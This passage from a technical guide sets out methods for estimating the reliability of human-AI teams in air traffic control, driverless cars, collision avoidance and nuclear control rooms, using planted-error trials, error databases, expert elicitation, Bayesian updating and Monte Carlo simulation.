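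The researchers should take most of the errors from mistakes ISA made on recorded traffic, since invented errors may be easier to spot. The sample should include silent failures, such as a fast arrival that ISA does not flag. It should also include conditions at the edge of what ISA can handle, since the National Academies committee found little guidance on testing teams in such conditions. Each controller should also work comparable traffic without ISA, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case.

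The participants should be working controllers, but hiring professionals does not make up for an unrealistic simulator. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024), in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, compared licensed nuclear operators with students on two simplified simulators. In tasks that required them to keep adjusting a control as conditions changed, operators made errors in 15 of 43 attempts on the simpler simulator and 1 of 128 on the more complex one. Students made errors in 22 of 44 and 5 of 118. For this type of task, the choice of simulator made far more difference than the choice of participants, though the exact tasks differed between the two simulators.

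Controllers have to know that ISA can make mistakes, as they would in service, but they must not know how many errors to expect or when. The people who score the recordings should not know which sequences were planted, because they may then see hesitation as a sign of detection. The researchers also have to define a miss in advance. A good definition is a clearance that follows the wrong sequence, or a correction that comes too late to help, whatever the controller says afterwards.

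When fitting a distribution to response times, it is better to enter unnoticed errors as "longer than the time available" than to leave them out. Suppose controllers correct 37 errors in six seconds on average and fail to notice three others. An analyst who reports a mean of six seconds has dropped the three slowest responses.

It also helps to record what prompted each correction. Park and colleagues used eye tracking to see when participants began to correct their own mistakes. Those who realised their mistake usually began within a couple of seconds. The others corrected theirs only when a later step in the procedure brought them back to the same equipment. A tower controller has no such step after a take-off clearance, so a study that let participants revisit their decisions would underestimate the miss rate.

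Finally, if eight controllers are given five errors each, the 40 results are not independent, because a careful controller will tend to catch all five. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of errors per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With k = 5 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the 40 errors give about as much information as 22 independent trials. The same 40 errors would give more information if they were spread over more controllers.

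### Why planted errors are too easy to catch

A controller who sees five wrong sequences in 50 arrivals soon learns to check every change. In real operations, the ISA in the earlier example would be wrong once in 1,000 arrivals, and a controller might work for weeks without seeing an error. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists who study search tasks call the prevalence effect. The miss rate from a planted-error study is therefore probably too low.

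Planting errors at the real rate would remove the problem, but planting 40 errors would take 40,000 arrivals, or 800 sessions of 50 arrivals each. Three other options take less work, but each has a drawback.

The researchers could plant errors at two different rates and extrapolate to rarer errors. Suppose controllers miss 3 of 40 errors when one arrival in ten has an error, and 6 of 40 when one in 100 does. The odds of a miss rise from 3/37 to 6/34, a factor of about 2.2. If they rise by the same factor when errors become ten times rarer again, the miss rate at one in 1,000 is about 0.28. But the second trial already takes 80 sessions, the difference between three and six misses could easily be chance, and nobody knows whether the odds would keep rising by that factor.

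They could count only the first error each controller meets after a long run of correct advice. This comes closest to the real situation, but it gives only one trial per person. If eight controllers all caught the error, the result would again exclude only miss rates above 31%. Excluding rates above 10% would take 29 controllers, all of whom caught it.

The assessor could instead treat the measured miss rate as a lower limit and take an upper limit from THERP. In the Alicante event tree, a miss rate of 0.08 leads to one possible collision in 12.5 million arrivals. THERP's value for high dependence, 0.55, leads to one in 1.8 million. If the airport's limit were one in a million, ISA would meet it at both miss rates, and the assessor would not need to know exactly how alert the participants were.

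### What the nuclear databases record

Nuclear regulators and researchers have spent years collecting the kind of human error data that aviation would need for ISA. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* (Chang, Bley and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission built because analysts lacked data for estimating error probabilities. The system collects results from training sessions that operators already attend. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed a second system, HuREX.

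*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) explains how the two differ. In SACADA, plant staff divide a scenario into training objectives, such as "isolate the damaged steam generator", and mark each crew's performance on them. They also record the type of thinking involved and conditions such as workload. In HuREX, specialists review videos and simulator logs and classify every small task in the procedure, such as reading a value or closing a valve. The HuREX data table for one digital control room has 45,000 rows.

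An error rate is then the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. Park and colleagues report these HuREX results with 90% intervals.

| Task | Errors | Opportunities | Estimated rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the state of an indicator | 19 | 9,572 | 0.002 | 0.0013 to 0.0029 |
| Operating a simple control | 37 | 2,762 | 0.014 | 0.010 to 0.017 |
| Telling a colleague to operate something | 53 | 830 | 0.064 | 0.051 to 0.079 |
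| Checking for abnormal readings | 0 | 1,594 | 0.0003 | Almost 0 to 0.0012 |
| Diagnosing the situation | 0 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.0002 to 0.15 |

The last two rows both have no errors, but the upper limit for diagnosis is more than 100 times as high as the other. Diagnosis is also the task most like judging whether an AI's advice makes sense, and it has the fewest observations.

Even with thousands of records, analysts have to decide which ones to use. Kim and colleagues compare four estimates for one emergency action, in which operators cool a reactor by injecting water and opening valves after all normal feedwater is lost.

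| Analysis | Data | Records used | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | SACADA | Same or similar conditions, 3 tasks | 0.019 |
| Azarm and colleagues | SACADA | Statistically similar conditions, 11 tasks | 0.039 |
| Kim and colleagues | HuREX | Small tasks in the procedures of a different plant | 0.039 |
| Nelson and colleagues | SACADA | Identical conditions only, 3 tasks | 0.061 |

The highest estimate is 3.2 times the lowest. Chang and Nelson used the same three tasks, but for the decision to start the emergency procedure, Chang's figure is 0.0034 and Nelson's is 0.053. Chang had 1,169 records for that decision because the analysis accepted similar conditions as well as exact matches. Accepting only exact matches quickly leaves too few records, since SACADA allows between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions, depending on the type of task. Chang's figure for noticing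 the alarm condition, 0.013, still comes from only 2 failures in 155 cases, so it is consistent with rates from about 0.002 to 0.046.

The HuREX estimate also contains a judgment. The records gave 0.078, and the analysts halved it because a later step in the procedure lets the crew check the result. They had no data on how often that step works, so they took 0.5 from an older rule for dependence.

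Neither system, as its developers describe it, has a category for judging an AI's recommendation. None of HuREX's 22 task types covers checking advice from a machine. When the event under study has different procedures or a different interface from the simulator that produced the data, Kim and colleagues also require an analysis of how the difference affects reliability. An AI adviser changes the interface, so an assessor can't simply take a rate from the table.

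The databases contain some evidence on related questions. In the digital control rooms, crews corrected only 65 of 251 recorded errors, whether the person who made the error noticed it or a colleague did. This 74% failure rate is near the top of the range from the medical trials. But these were human errors, and some may have had no signs that the crew could notice.

Park and colleagues also estimated that, on the simpler of their two simulators, errors were 2.7 times as likely in tasks that used automatic control as in manual ones. For students the factor was 4.1, and for licensed operators the difference was not statistically significant. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic system was raising the reactor's power. The system was ordinary automation that gave no advice, so the finding supports including silent failures in a planted-error study but does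 not provide a rate for them.

The record format may be the most useful thing to copy from both databases. If separate projects all recorded the conditions, the advice, the right answer, the person's action and the time it took for every simulator session with an AI tool, they could pool their results. Forty airports together might supply 3,000 trials, which eight controllers at one airport never will.

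### Asking experts

Some inputs will have no data when the decision is due. Kim and colleagues expect to need expert judgment for conditions that training seldom covers, such as large earthquakes and control room fires. At Alicante, the obvious candidate for expert judgment is the probability that no go-around happens in time after a wrong sequence and a late clearance.

Structured elicitation is a set of rules for getting such a number from people while limiting the usual biases. The analyst first phrases the question as a count, such as "Of 100 such late clearances, in how many would the crew fail to go around in time?" Pilots, controllers and human factors specialists then see the same evidence, and each privately writes down a low, a high and a best estimate. They explain their reasons to each other, then revise their estimates privately so that the most senior person does not set the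 answer. The analyst keeps the individual estimates because wide disagreement indicates uncertainty.

Calibration means checking whether an expert's stated confidence is justified. The analyst adds questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't, such as last year's go-around rate at a similar airport. If an expert gives 90% intervals for ten of these questions, about nine should contain the true value. If only five do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 times.

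Roger Cooke's "classical model", the best-known method of this kind, gives more weight to experts who do well on the test questions. Suppose a well-calibrated expert puts a miss rate at 0.2 and a poorly calibrated one puts it at 0.02. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 0.11, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.18.

The weights are only as relevant as the test questions they are based on. A pilot who knows go-around statistics well may know no more than anyone else about how controllers treat an AI that is nearly always right, and few questions on that subject have known answers that could be used to test experts. Expert judgment is therefore weakest for P(M | W) and should serve as a starting point for a trial of that input.

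### Updating an estimate with trial results

Bayesian updating combines a starting estimate, called the prior, with new data. The usual prior for a probability such as P(M | W) is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works as if someone had already seen *a* misses and *b* catches. Beta(1, 9) therefore has a mean of 0.1 and the weight of ten observations. It is vague, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.34.

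To update it, the analyst adds the new misses to a and the new catches to b. If controllers miss 3 of 40 planted errors and catch 37, the result is

Beta(1 + 3, 9 + 37) = Beta(4, 46)

The new mean is 4/50, or 0.08. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.17, which a spreadsheet can calculate with its inverse beta function. This is the same calculation that Nelson and colleagues applied to SACADA:

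new estimate = (prior estimate × prior weight + failures)/(prior weight + trials)

In this example, the estimate is (0.1 × 10 + 3)/(10 + 40), or 0.08 again. Nelson and colleagues gave their prior a weight of only 0.001, so that the records would determine the result wherever they existed.

With 40 trials, the prior still affects the estimate noticeably. An assessor who expected high dependence might start from a mean of 0.55 with the same weight of ten and get 8.5/50, or 0.17. With 30 misses in 400 planted errors, the two assessors would get 0.076 and 0.087, and the difference would hardly affect the decision. An assessor with a small trial should therefore report the result under at least two defensible priors.

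The interval accounts only for chance variation. If the participants were more alert than controllers in service, planting more errors would narrow the interval around a rate that is too low. The interval from 0.02 to 0.17 already excludes the 0.28 that the trend across error rates suggested. The interval is also too narrow because the errors are clustered within people, by about a fifth if the 40 errors carry only as much information as 22 independent ones.

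### What 271 million driverless miles can establish

Large fleets offer another kind of evidence because they have accidents often enough to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas, compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of streets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
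|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, about three of them serious, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, about 58 of them serious. Three is a small count, but Waymo drove so many miles that the 95% upper limit on its serious crash rate, about 0.03 per million miles, is still less than a sixth of the human rate.

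Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on its rate of such crashes in each city. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles give a bound of 0.045 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the data do not yet establish that Waymo is safer there.

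Waymo analysed its own crashes, but it took them from mandatory federal reports and publishes the data for others to check. The human benchmark is less certain because many human crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the injury figures with a national estimate that may not fit each city. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage.

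Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead if one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure.

These results cover the whole operation: the software, the vehicles, the choice of streets and the people who help remotely. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company explains that remote staff do not drive or continuously watch the cars. A car that is unsure sends a question, a person answers, and the car can use or reject the answer. The usual roles are reversed, since the human gives the advice and the AI has to catch the human's mistakes. The number of uncaught human errors is

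requests × P(answer wrong) × P(car follows it | answer wrong)

None of these three numbers is public. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Staffing figures hardly help, because the rate also depends on how many requests each person answers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time and drove about four million miles a week. That would mean one request every 340 miles if each person answered one an hour, or one every six miles if each answered one a minute.

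The crash rate could look the same whether remote staff prevented many crashes and caused a few, or made almost no difference. Some of their errors would never appear in crash data. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026) gives a preliminary account of one such error in Austin in January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody crashed, so the event adds nothing to the injury count.

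All seven companies had told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows that this safeguard can fail, but we can't estimate a failure rate from it because the number of trials is unknown.

Waymo could measure both missing probabilities without any risk on the road. It could replay recorded requests with known answers to remote staff during normal shifts and count the wrong replies. It could also feed wrong replies to the driving software in simulation and count how many it follows. Because the second test is automated, Waymo could run it thousands of times and support a claim of 1 in 1,000 for the car long before it could for the staff.

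## Simulating the team over time

An event tree fixes the order of events in advance and gives each branch one probability. This works when each person or system acts once and either succeeds or fails. It works less well when exact times matter, when small delays add up, or when the human and the AI keep reacting to each other. In those cases, an analyst can simulate the operation second by second, repeat the simulation many times, and count how often it ends badly.

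Suppose that ISA, the Alicante sequencing tool, moves a departure ahead of an arrival, and the departing aircraft has to start its take-off within 40 seconds. On average, ISA takes 5 seconds to settle the new order, the controller takes 12 to notice it and give the clearance, and the crew take 15 to line up and start. The standard deviations are 2, 5 and 4 seconds. If these times are independent and normally distributed, the total averages 32 seconds and exceeds 40 in about 12% of cases. In a tree, the analyst might call a step "late" if it takes more than two standard deviations longer than average. At least one step is late in only about 7% of cases, so in at least two of every five overruns no step was late and the tree would record a success.

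Reactions are even harder to draw as branches. If the controller hesitates, ISA may recalculate and change the order again, giving the controller another change to notice. Stroeve and colleagues want safety methods to account for such feedback loops during normal variation as well as after failures.

### Collision avoidance as a precedent

Since the early 1980s, aviation has used simulation to quantify the risk of pilots working with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a last safeguard against mid-air collisions. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates when they will come closest. If that moment is less than about 15 to 35 seconds away, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are likely to pass too close, TCAS instructs the crew to climb, descend or level off. On most aircraft, the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. If the conflict continues,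 TCAS can strengthen or reverse its instruction.

TCAS follows fixed rules and is not AI. Its successor, ACAS Xa, looks up its decisions in tables that its developers computed with an optimisation method related to reinforcement learning.

With TCAS, as at Alicante, the automation advises and a person has seconds to act. But pilots must follow a TCAS instruction unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, whereas the controller is supposed to judge whether ISA is right. The TCAS studies therefore mostly provide evidence about people who ignore good advice, and much less about P(M | W), the chance that a person misses an AI error.

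### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so analysts count simulated near-collisions. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) defines one as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision. The standard measure is

risk ratio = P(near-collision with the system) / P(near-collision without it)

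The International Civil Aviation Organization requires a ratio of 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 when both have one, according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022).

To calculate the ratio, analysts need an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to each other. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used a model based on nine months of US radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. They generated 500,000 artificial encounters from the model and simulated each one with different equipment and pilots. The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds, then accelerates at 0.25 g towards the required rate of climb or descent.

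| Situation | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model | Near-collisions, US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aircraft has TCAS | 100% | 100% | 1 in 20,000 flight hours |
| Both have it, both pilots respond | 1.59% | 2.0% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Both have it, one pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% | 1 in 210,000 |
| Only one aircraft has it | 12.29% | 22.1% | 1 in 160,000 |

The last column multiplies the ratio by the modelled rate of near-collisions without TCAS, as if every encounter were of that kind.

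If one pilot does not respond to TCAS, a near-collision becomes six times as likely in the US model and ten times as likely in the European one. TCAS itself causes some of the increase. Of the 9.61 percentage points, 5.34 are near-collisions that TCAS failed to prevent, and 4.27 are near-collisions that would not have happened without it. When both pilots respond, near-collisions caused by TCAS account for only 0.31 points. Presumably the difference arises because the responding aircraft's manoeuvre relies on the other aircraft manoeuvring too.

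The ratio also depends heavily on the encounter model. Espindle and colleagues point out that more of the aircraft in the European model are climbing or descending, which makes their paths harder for TCAS to predict. This probably explains only a small part of the difference between the US and European ratios. With an older version of TCAS on one aircraft, the US ratio was 10.8% against level traffic and 16.1% against other traffic. Weighting these ratios by the European mix of traffic would give only about 14%, compared with the 23% that the European model produced.

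An airspace with a lower ratio can still be less safe. In the models, US aircraft meet each other seven times as often as European ones, so with TCAS and responsive pilots, the US has about six times as many near-collisions per flight hour despite its lower ratio.

### Pilots who respond late or not at all

The 2011 *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, simulated the autopilot flying the manoeuvre. Its ratios are higher than those above because the simulated traffic included aircraft without TCAS. With pilots flying by hand and about 20% of them not responding, the ratio was 32.3%.

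| Autopilot delay | Risk ratio if all aircraft respond | Risk ratio if the same share still do not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| 4 seconds | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 5 seconds | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| 7 seconds | 22.9% | 38.6% |

When every aircraft responds, lengthening the delay from three to seven seconds doubles the risk. But getting the last 20% to respond reduces the risk more than making the others respond faster. At a delay of five seconds, full compliance cuts the ratio from 33.0% to 15.5%, whereas shortening the delay to three seconds without improving compliance cuts it only to 30.3%.

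The delays in the table are for the autopilot, so the table is only a rough guide to the effect of slow human responses. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to the first instruction but only 2.5 seconds for later ones. The autopilot takes the full delay every time, so an autopilot with a five-second delay can do slightly worse than the pilots.

These decimals are much more precise than the evidence on how often real pilots respond. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which only 13% of responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, reports that pilots near large US airports responded to 62% of climb and descend instructions between 2008 and 2016. In European data, pilots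 had ignored or contradicted 27% of such instructions after eight seconds. In a survey of pilots, non-compliance across all instructions was about 11%. These figures differ partly because the studies counted different things as a response.

Validation studies usually allow for non-response by mixing two simulated results. If R is the share of instructions that pilots follow, the mixture is

R × (ratio if both respond) + (1 − R) × (ratio if one does not)

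This leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds and TCAS has no effect at all. If each pilot decides independently, the full calculation with the US ratios is

R² × 1.59% + 2R(1 − R) × 9.61% + (1 − R)² × 100%

| Instructions followed | Usual mixture | Including two silent pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 62% | 4.6% | 20% |

At a response rate of 62%, the missing case more than quadruples the ratio. The 20% figure is probably too high, because pilots often ignore TCAS when they can see the other aircraft and know it is not a threat. In the survey, 45% of the reasons for not following an instruction were of this kind. But if pilots respond less often in the encounters that are hardest to resolve, any calculation that uses an average response rate will understate the risk.

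### An agent-based simulation, step by step

The pilots in these studies are simple: they respond in a standard way or not at all. In agent-based simulation, each person and system is a separate agent with its own state and its own variable behaviour. The method is called Monte Carlo when the computer draws the variable parts at random and repeats the run many times. The Dutch study did this for TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa:

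1. Define the agents and their states. Each of two aircraft has sensors, a collision avoidance system and a crew. An aircraft's state includes its position and speed, and a crew's state includes whether they are following an instruction. The avoidance systems run working TCAS or ACAS Xa code, so the analyst has to model only the people, sensors and aircraft.
2. Generate encounters. The study used eight sets of 50,000, with and without turns, changes in climb or descent, and near-collisions.
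3. Draw the sensor errors, such as an altimeter bias with a standard deviation of about 54 feet.
4. Draw the crew's behaviour. In one version, each crew has a 10% chance of ignoring the first instruction. Otherwise, they start after 2.5 seconds plus a random time that averages another 2.5. The random time has a lognormal distribution, which is never negative and includes a few very slow responses.
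5. Run the encounter, with systems and crews reacting to each other until the aircraft have passed.
6. Repeat each encounter 20 times with new random draws, which gives a million runs per set.
7. Divide the number of near-collisions by the number of runs and calculate a confidence interval.
8. Change one assumption and repeat everything. This is a sensitivity analysis, and it identifies the inputs that matter most.

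Crew behaviour mattered most, far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. In encounters where aircraft changed their rate of climb or descent, one silent crew made a near-collision 8.5 to 11.8 times as likely.

The results also depended on what crews did after ignoring the first instruction. If they ignored later instructions too, 1.0% to 2.1% of the threatened near-collisions still happened, depending on the encounter set and the system. If they usually obeyed a later instruction, the range was 0.12% to 0.95%. The initial response rate was 90% in both cases, so an event tree with a single "pilot responds" branch would give the same result for both.

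Very small differences in sensor error could also lead to very different outcomes. In one encounter with a silent crew, they led TCAS to give the other crew different instructions, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart in one run and 53 feet apart in another. Thirteen of the 20 runs of this encounter ended in a near-collision.

This sensitivity makes it unreliable to simulate each encounter without altimeter errors and correct the result afterwards, a common shortcut in earlier validation studies. For encounters with turns but no change in climb or descent, the shortcut made the estimated near-collision rate about 5% too low for TCAS and 39% too low for ACAS Xa. The Dutch study suggests that the error may be larger for ACAS Xa because its developers tuned it with estimates that contained the same error. An AI adviser optimised in a simulator could have the same problem, so the assessor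 should test it in a different simulator.

EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours for its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It found ACAS Xa 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots respond, and about 47% safer when one pilot does not. This advantage may be somewhat overstated because EUROCONTROL added altimeter errors after the simulation. The Dutch study's percentages cannot be used to correct for this, because that study tested an earlier version on artificial encounters.

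### Finding rare failures

Computing time is rarely the main obstacle. The Dutch researchers ran 50,000 TCAS simulations in ten minutes on an ordinary eight-core computer. But a failure that occurs once in 100 million runs would take weeks to appear once, so analysts use techniques that make rare failures occur more often in the simulation.

Importance sampling, which Espindle and colleagues used, runs the dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then gives those runs less weight. Take the earlier Alicante example, in which unusual wind affects 5% of arrivals. Uncaught ISA errors occur in 0.525% of those arrivals and 0.005% of the others. In 20,000 ordinary runs, an analyst would expect only about six uncaught errors. If half the runs have unusual wind, the expected number is 53. Each unusual-wind run then counts as 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 of a run, and each normal one as 0.95/0.5, or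 1.9:

(52.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.9) / 20,000 = 0.00031

This is the same rate as before, from more than eight times as many events.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a different technique that uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways a system can fail. Its developers applied it to ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xa. Designers can study the failure scenarios it finds, but analysts still need a sampling method to estimate how often failures occur overall.

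### A runway model with an AI adviser

The runway-incursion model proposed for ISA does not exist yet, but a much simpler version with invented numbers can show what it would add to the event tree.

In the sequence change from the distraction scenario, the landing comes after 120 seconds, the departure takes 70 seconds, and the clearance comes after 10 seconds, or 45 if the controller is distracted. Here the landing and clearance times are averages, with standard deviations of 8 seconds for the landing, 4 for a prompt clearance and 10 for a slow one. The controller is distracted in one case in ten. Unless someone intervenes, the departing aircraft will still be on the runway at landing time in about 3.5% of these changes, nearly always after a slow clearance.

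Suppose the developers now let ISA cancel the departure's slot if the controller has not used it within 35 seconds, and four out of five distracted controllers notice the cancellation. The conflict rate falls to about 0.7%. But controllers who know that ISA cancels old slots may watch the gap less closely. If slow clearances rose from 10% to 30% of cases, the conflict rate would be 2.1%, and if they rose to 49%, the benefit would disappear. An assessor could draw a tree for each of these situations, but only after working out that controllers might change their behaviour.

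A realistic model would need four further things to represent ISA and its user:

- ISA's own software, or a model of its errors by wind and aircraft type. Errors have to persist from one update to the next, since a landing time that is wrong now will probably still be wrong in five seconds.
- The controller's miss rate and response times, ideally from a trial with planted errors.
- A rule for how a long run of correct advice changes the controller's checking.
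- A link from the controller's overrides back to ISA's next sequence.

The third item has the least data. Nobody has measured how fast a tower controller's checking declines, so the analyst would have to try several rules for the decline and report the range of results.

The analyst would also need to remove the effect of controllers' corrections from the recorded traffic at Alicante, or they would underestimate how often conflicts arise. EUROCONTROL did something similar before building its encounter model. It removed the effect of past TCAS instructions from its radar tracks so that simulated aircraft would not start to avoid each other before the simulated TCAS had issued any instructions.

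### Simulated control-room crews

A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction has few choices, but a reactor crew may spend hours working out what is wrong, and its members influence each other throughout. Nuclear safety researchers therefore developed IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in a Crew context), which models each operator in three stages: taking in information, deciding and acting. Shaping factors such as attention and task complexity affect each stage. For example, an operator may misread a pressure gauge, make a decision that suits the mistaken reading, and carry it out correctly.

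A 2025 extension, Team-Centered IDAC, also models how the crew divide up tasks and deal with each other's errors. Correa-Jullian and colleagues propose using it for remote operators and driverless cars. Correcting an error means detecting it, pointing it out and fixing it, and in a mixed team either the operator or the car might do each step. They give no error rates for this proposal or for their shaping factors for the car.

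*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replaced such hand-built rules with language models. The study simulated the control-room crews at Three Mile Island in 1979, where operators misunderstood a loss of coolant for 138 minutes, and at Chernobyl in 1986. Each crew had three agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, each prompted with a real crew member's role, knowledge, rank and likely behaviour under stress. The agents took turns speaking in a shared conversation while the program fed in plant events from the historical timeline. A separate agent then scored the conversation on five indicators.

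Of 50 runs, 42 produced a complete set of scores: 23 for Three Mile Island and 19 for Chernobyl.

| Indicator | Three Mile Island: simulated | Historical | Chernobyl: simulated | Historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct diagnosis | 134 minutes | 138 minutes | Never, in all 19 runs | Never |
| Incorrect procedural decisions | 37% (range 0–100%) | About 36% | 36% (range 0–100%) | 0–15% |
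| Concerns unspoken or dismissed | 100% | About 100% | 100% | About 100% |
| Pressure passed down the ranks | 11 of 23 runs | Yes | 19 of 19 runs | Yes |
| Attachment to a wrong explanation (0–10) | 4.4 | 3 or more | 0.2 | Not applicable |

A run passed if it met every criterion Xiao and colleagues set for that accident. Ten of the 23 runs simulating Three Mile Island passed (43.5%), as did ten of the 19 simulating Chernobyl (52.6%). Every failure was due to the score for incorrect procedures. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to the scoring agent and consider the simulated behaviour sound, but without human raters nobody can tell whether the scores or the behaviour varied.

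The close match on diagnosis time is weaker evidence than it looks. Each round represented about ten minutes, so the four-minute difference is smaller than the model's time step. More importantly, a hidden moderator privately steered agents back towards the historical record when they recovered too early, reasoned better than the real operators had, or challenged a superior too boldly. In pilot runs without the moderator, agents found the right diagnosis much sooner. The language model's training data also very probably included accounts of both accidents.

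These agents did not make the operators' mistakes on their own. This matters for prediction because a new control room has no historical record for a moderator to follow. If the crew's adviser is also a language model, simulated operators may share its blind spots, or recognise its errors, for reasons that do not apply to people.

Xiao and colleagues compared their simulated crews only with the two accidents, not with real crews in a simulator. A stronger test would include events that crews usually handle well, such as those in the nuclear training databases. If the simulated crews still suppressed every concern in those events, suppression could not be used to distinguish a good crew from a bad one. Until someone runs such a test, the method is better for suggesting scenarios, such as a junior operator who doubts the AI but stays silent, than for estimating probabilities. The pass rates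 measure only how often a run resembled an accident that had already happened, so they are not failure probabilities.

### More detail, more assumptions

Simulation can reveal a flaw before it contributes to an accident. In early 2000, European analysts found through modelling that TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, sometimes failed to reverse an instruction that was no longer working. Nobody corrected the flaw in time, and it probably contributed to a near-collision over Japan in 2001 and to the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002.

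Only monitoring of real flights revealed the other problem. When TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", unexpectedly many pilots did the opposite of what was required, for example by climbing faster instead of more slowly. The designers changed the words to "Level off, level off". Simulations in which the pilot always understands the announcement could not have revealed this problem, even over millions of runs.

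Each behaviour that an analyst adds also needs data. The variable pilot in the Dutch study only has to climb, descend or level off, but it requires nine numbers: three response probabilities, three for the delay and three for the acceleration. A controller who can question, ignore or override ISA would need many more, and most would start as guesses. An analyst who already knows the result could usually find guesses to match it, as with the display ratings in SPAR-H.

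It therefore makes sense to simulate only the part of the operation where timing or feedback could change the answer. At Alicante, an event tree can still represent how often ISA gives a wrong sequence. A simulation can estimate the chance that a late clearance leaves two aircraft needing the runway at once, and the analyst can enter that probability in the tree.

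## Checking the result and keeping it valid

Reviewers often receive an assessment as a single figure, such as one possible collision in 10 million arrivals. Before accepting or rejecting it, the reviewer needs to know how wrong the figure could be and whether an error of that size would change the decision. An accepted figure can also go out of date, so the reviewer and the operator should agree in advance on what would require another review.

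### Carrying uncertainty through to the result

Some uncertainty is random variation, which remains however much the analyst learns. For example, nobody can say whether the controller will be distracted when a particular flight arrives tomorrow. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, is lack of knowledge that more data can reduce, such as not knowing the controllers' true miss rate.

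Suppose the Alicante tower receives 100 wrong sequences a year from ISA and the average miss rate is 20%. If half the controllers miss 5% and the other half miss 35%, the tower will miss about 20 a year, and training the weaker half would help. If all the controllers are alike but the analyst can't tell whether their miss rate is 5% or 35%, the tower will miss either about 5 or about 35 a year. The airport would then need a trial to measure the rate before it could decide whether training is needed.

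A simulation can separate random variation from lack of knowledge by using two loops. The outer loop draws one possible value for each uncertain input, such as a miss rate of 0.07. The inner loop simulates the operation many times with those values and produces one accident rate. After the outer loop has run thousands of times, the spread of accident rates shows how much the lack of knowledge affects the result. An event tree needs only the outer loop, because its probabilities already average over the random variation.

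There is a shortcut when the inputs multiply. Analysts often describe an uncertain probability by its median and an error factor (EF), which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. If the inputs are independent and have lognormal distributions, then

ln EF(total) = √[(ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + …]

The error factors below are invented.

| Quantity | Median | Error factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
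| Wrong sequence from ISA | 0.001 | 3 | 0.00033 to 0.003 |
| Controller misses it | 0.1 | 3 | 0.033 to 0.3 |
| No timely go-around | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Possible collision, per arrival | 1 in 10 million | 16 | 1 in 160 million to 1 in 620,000 |

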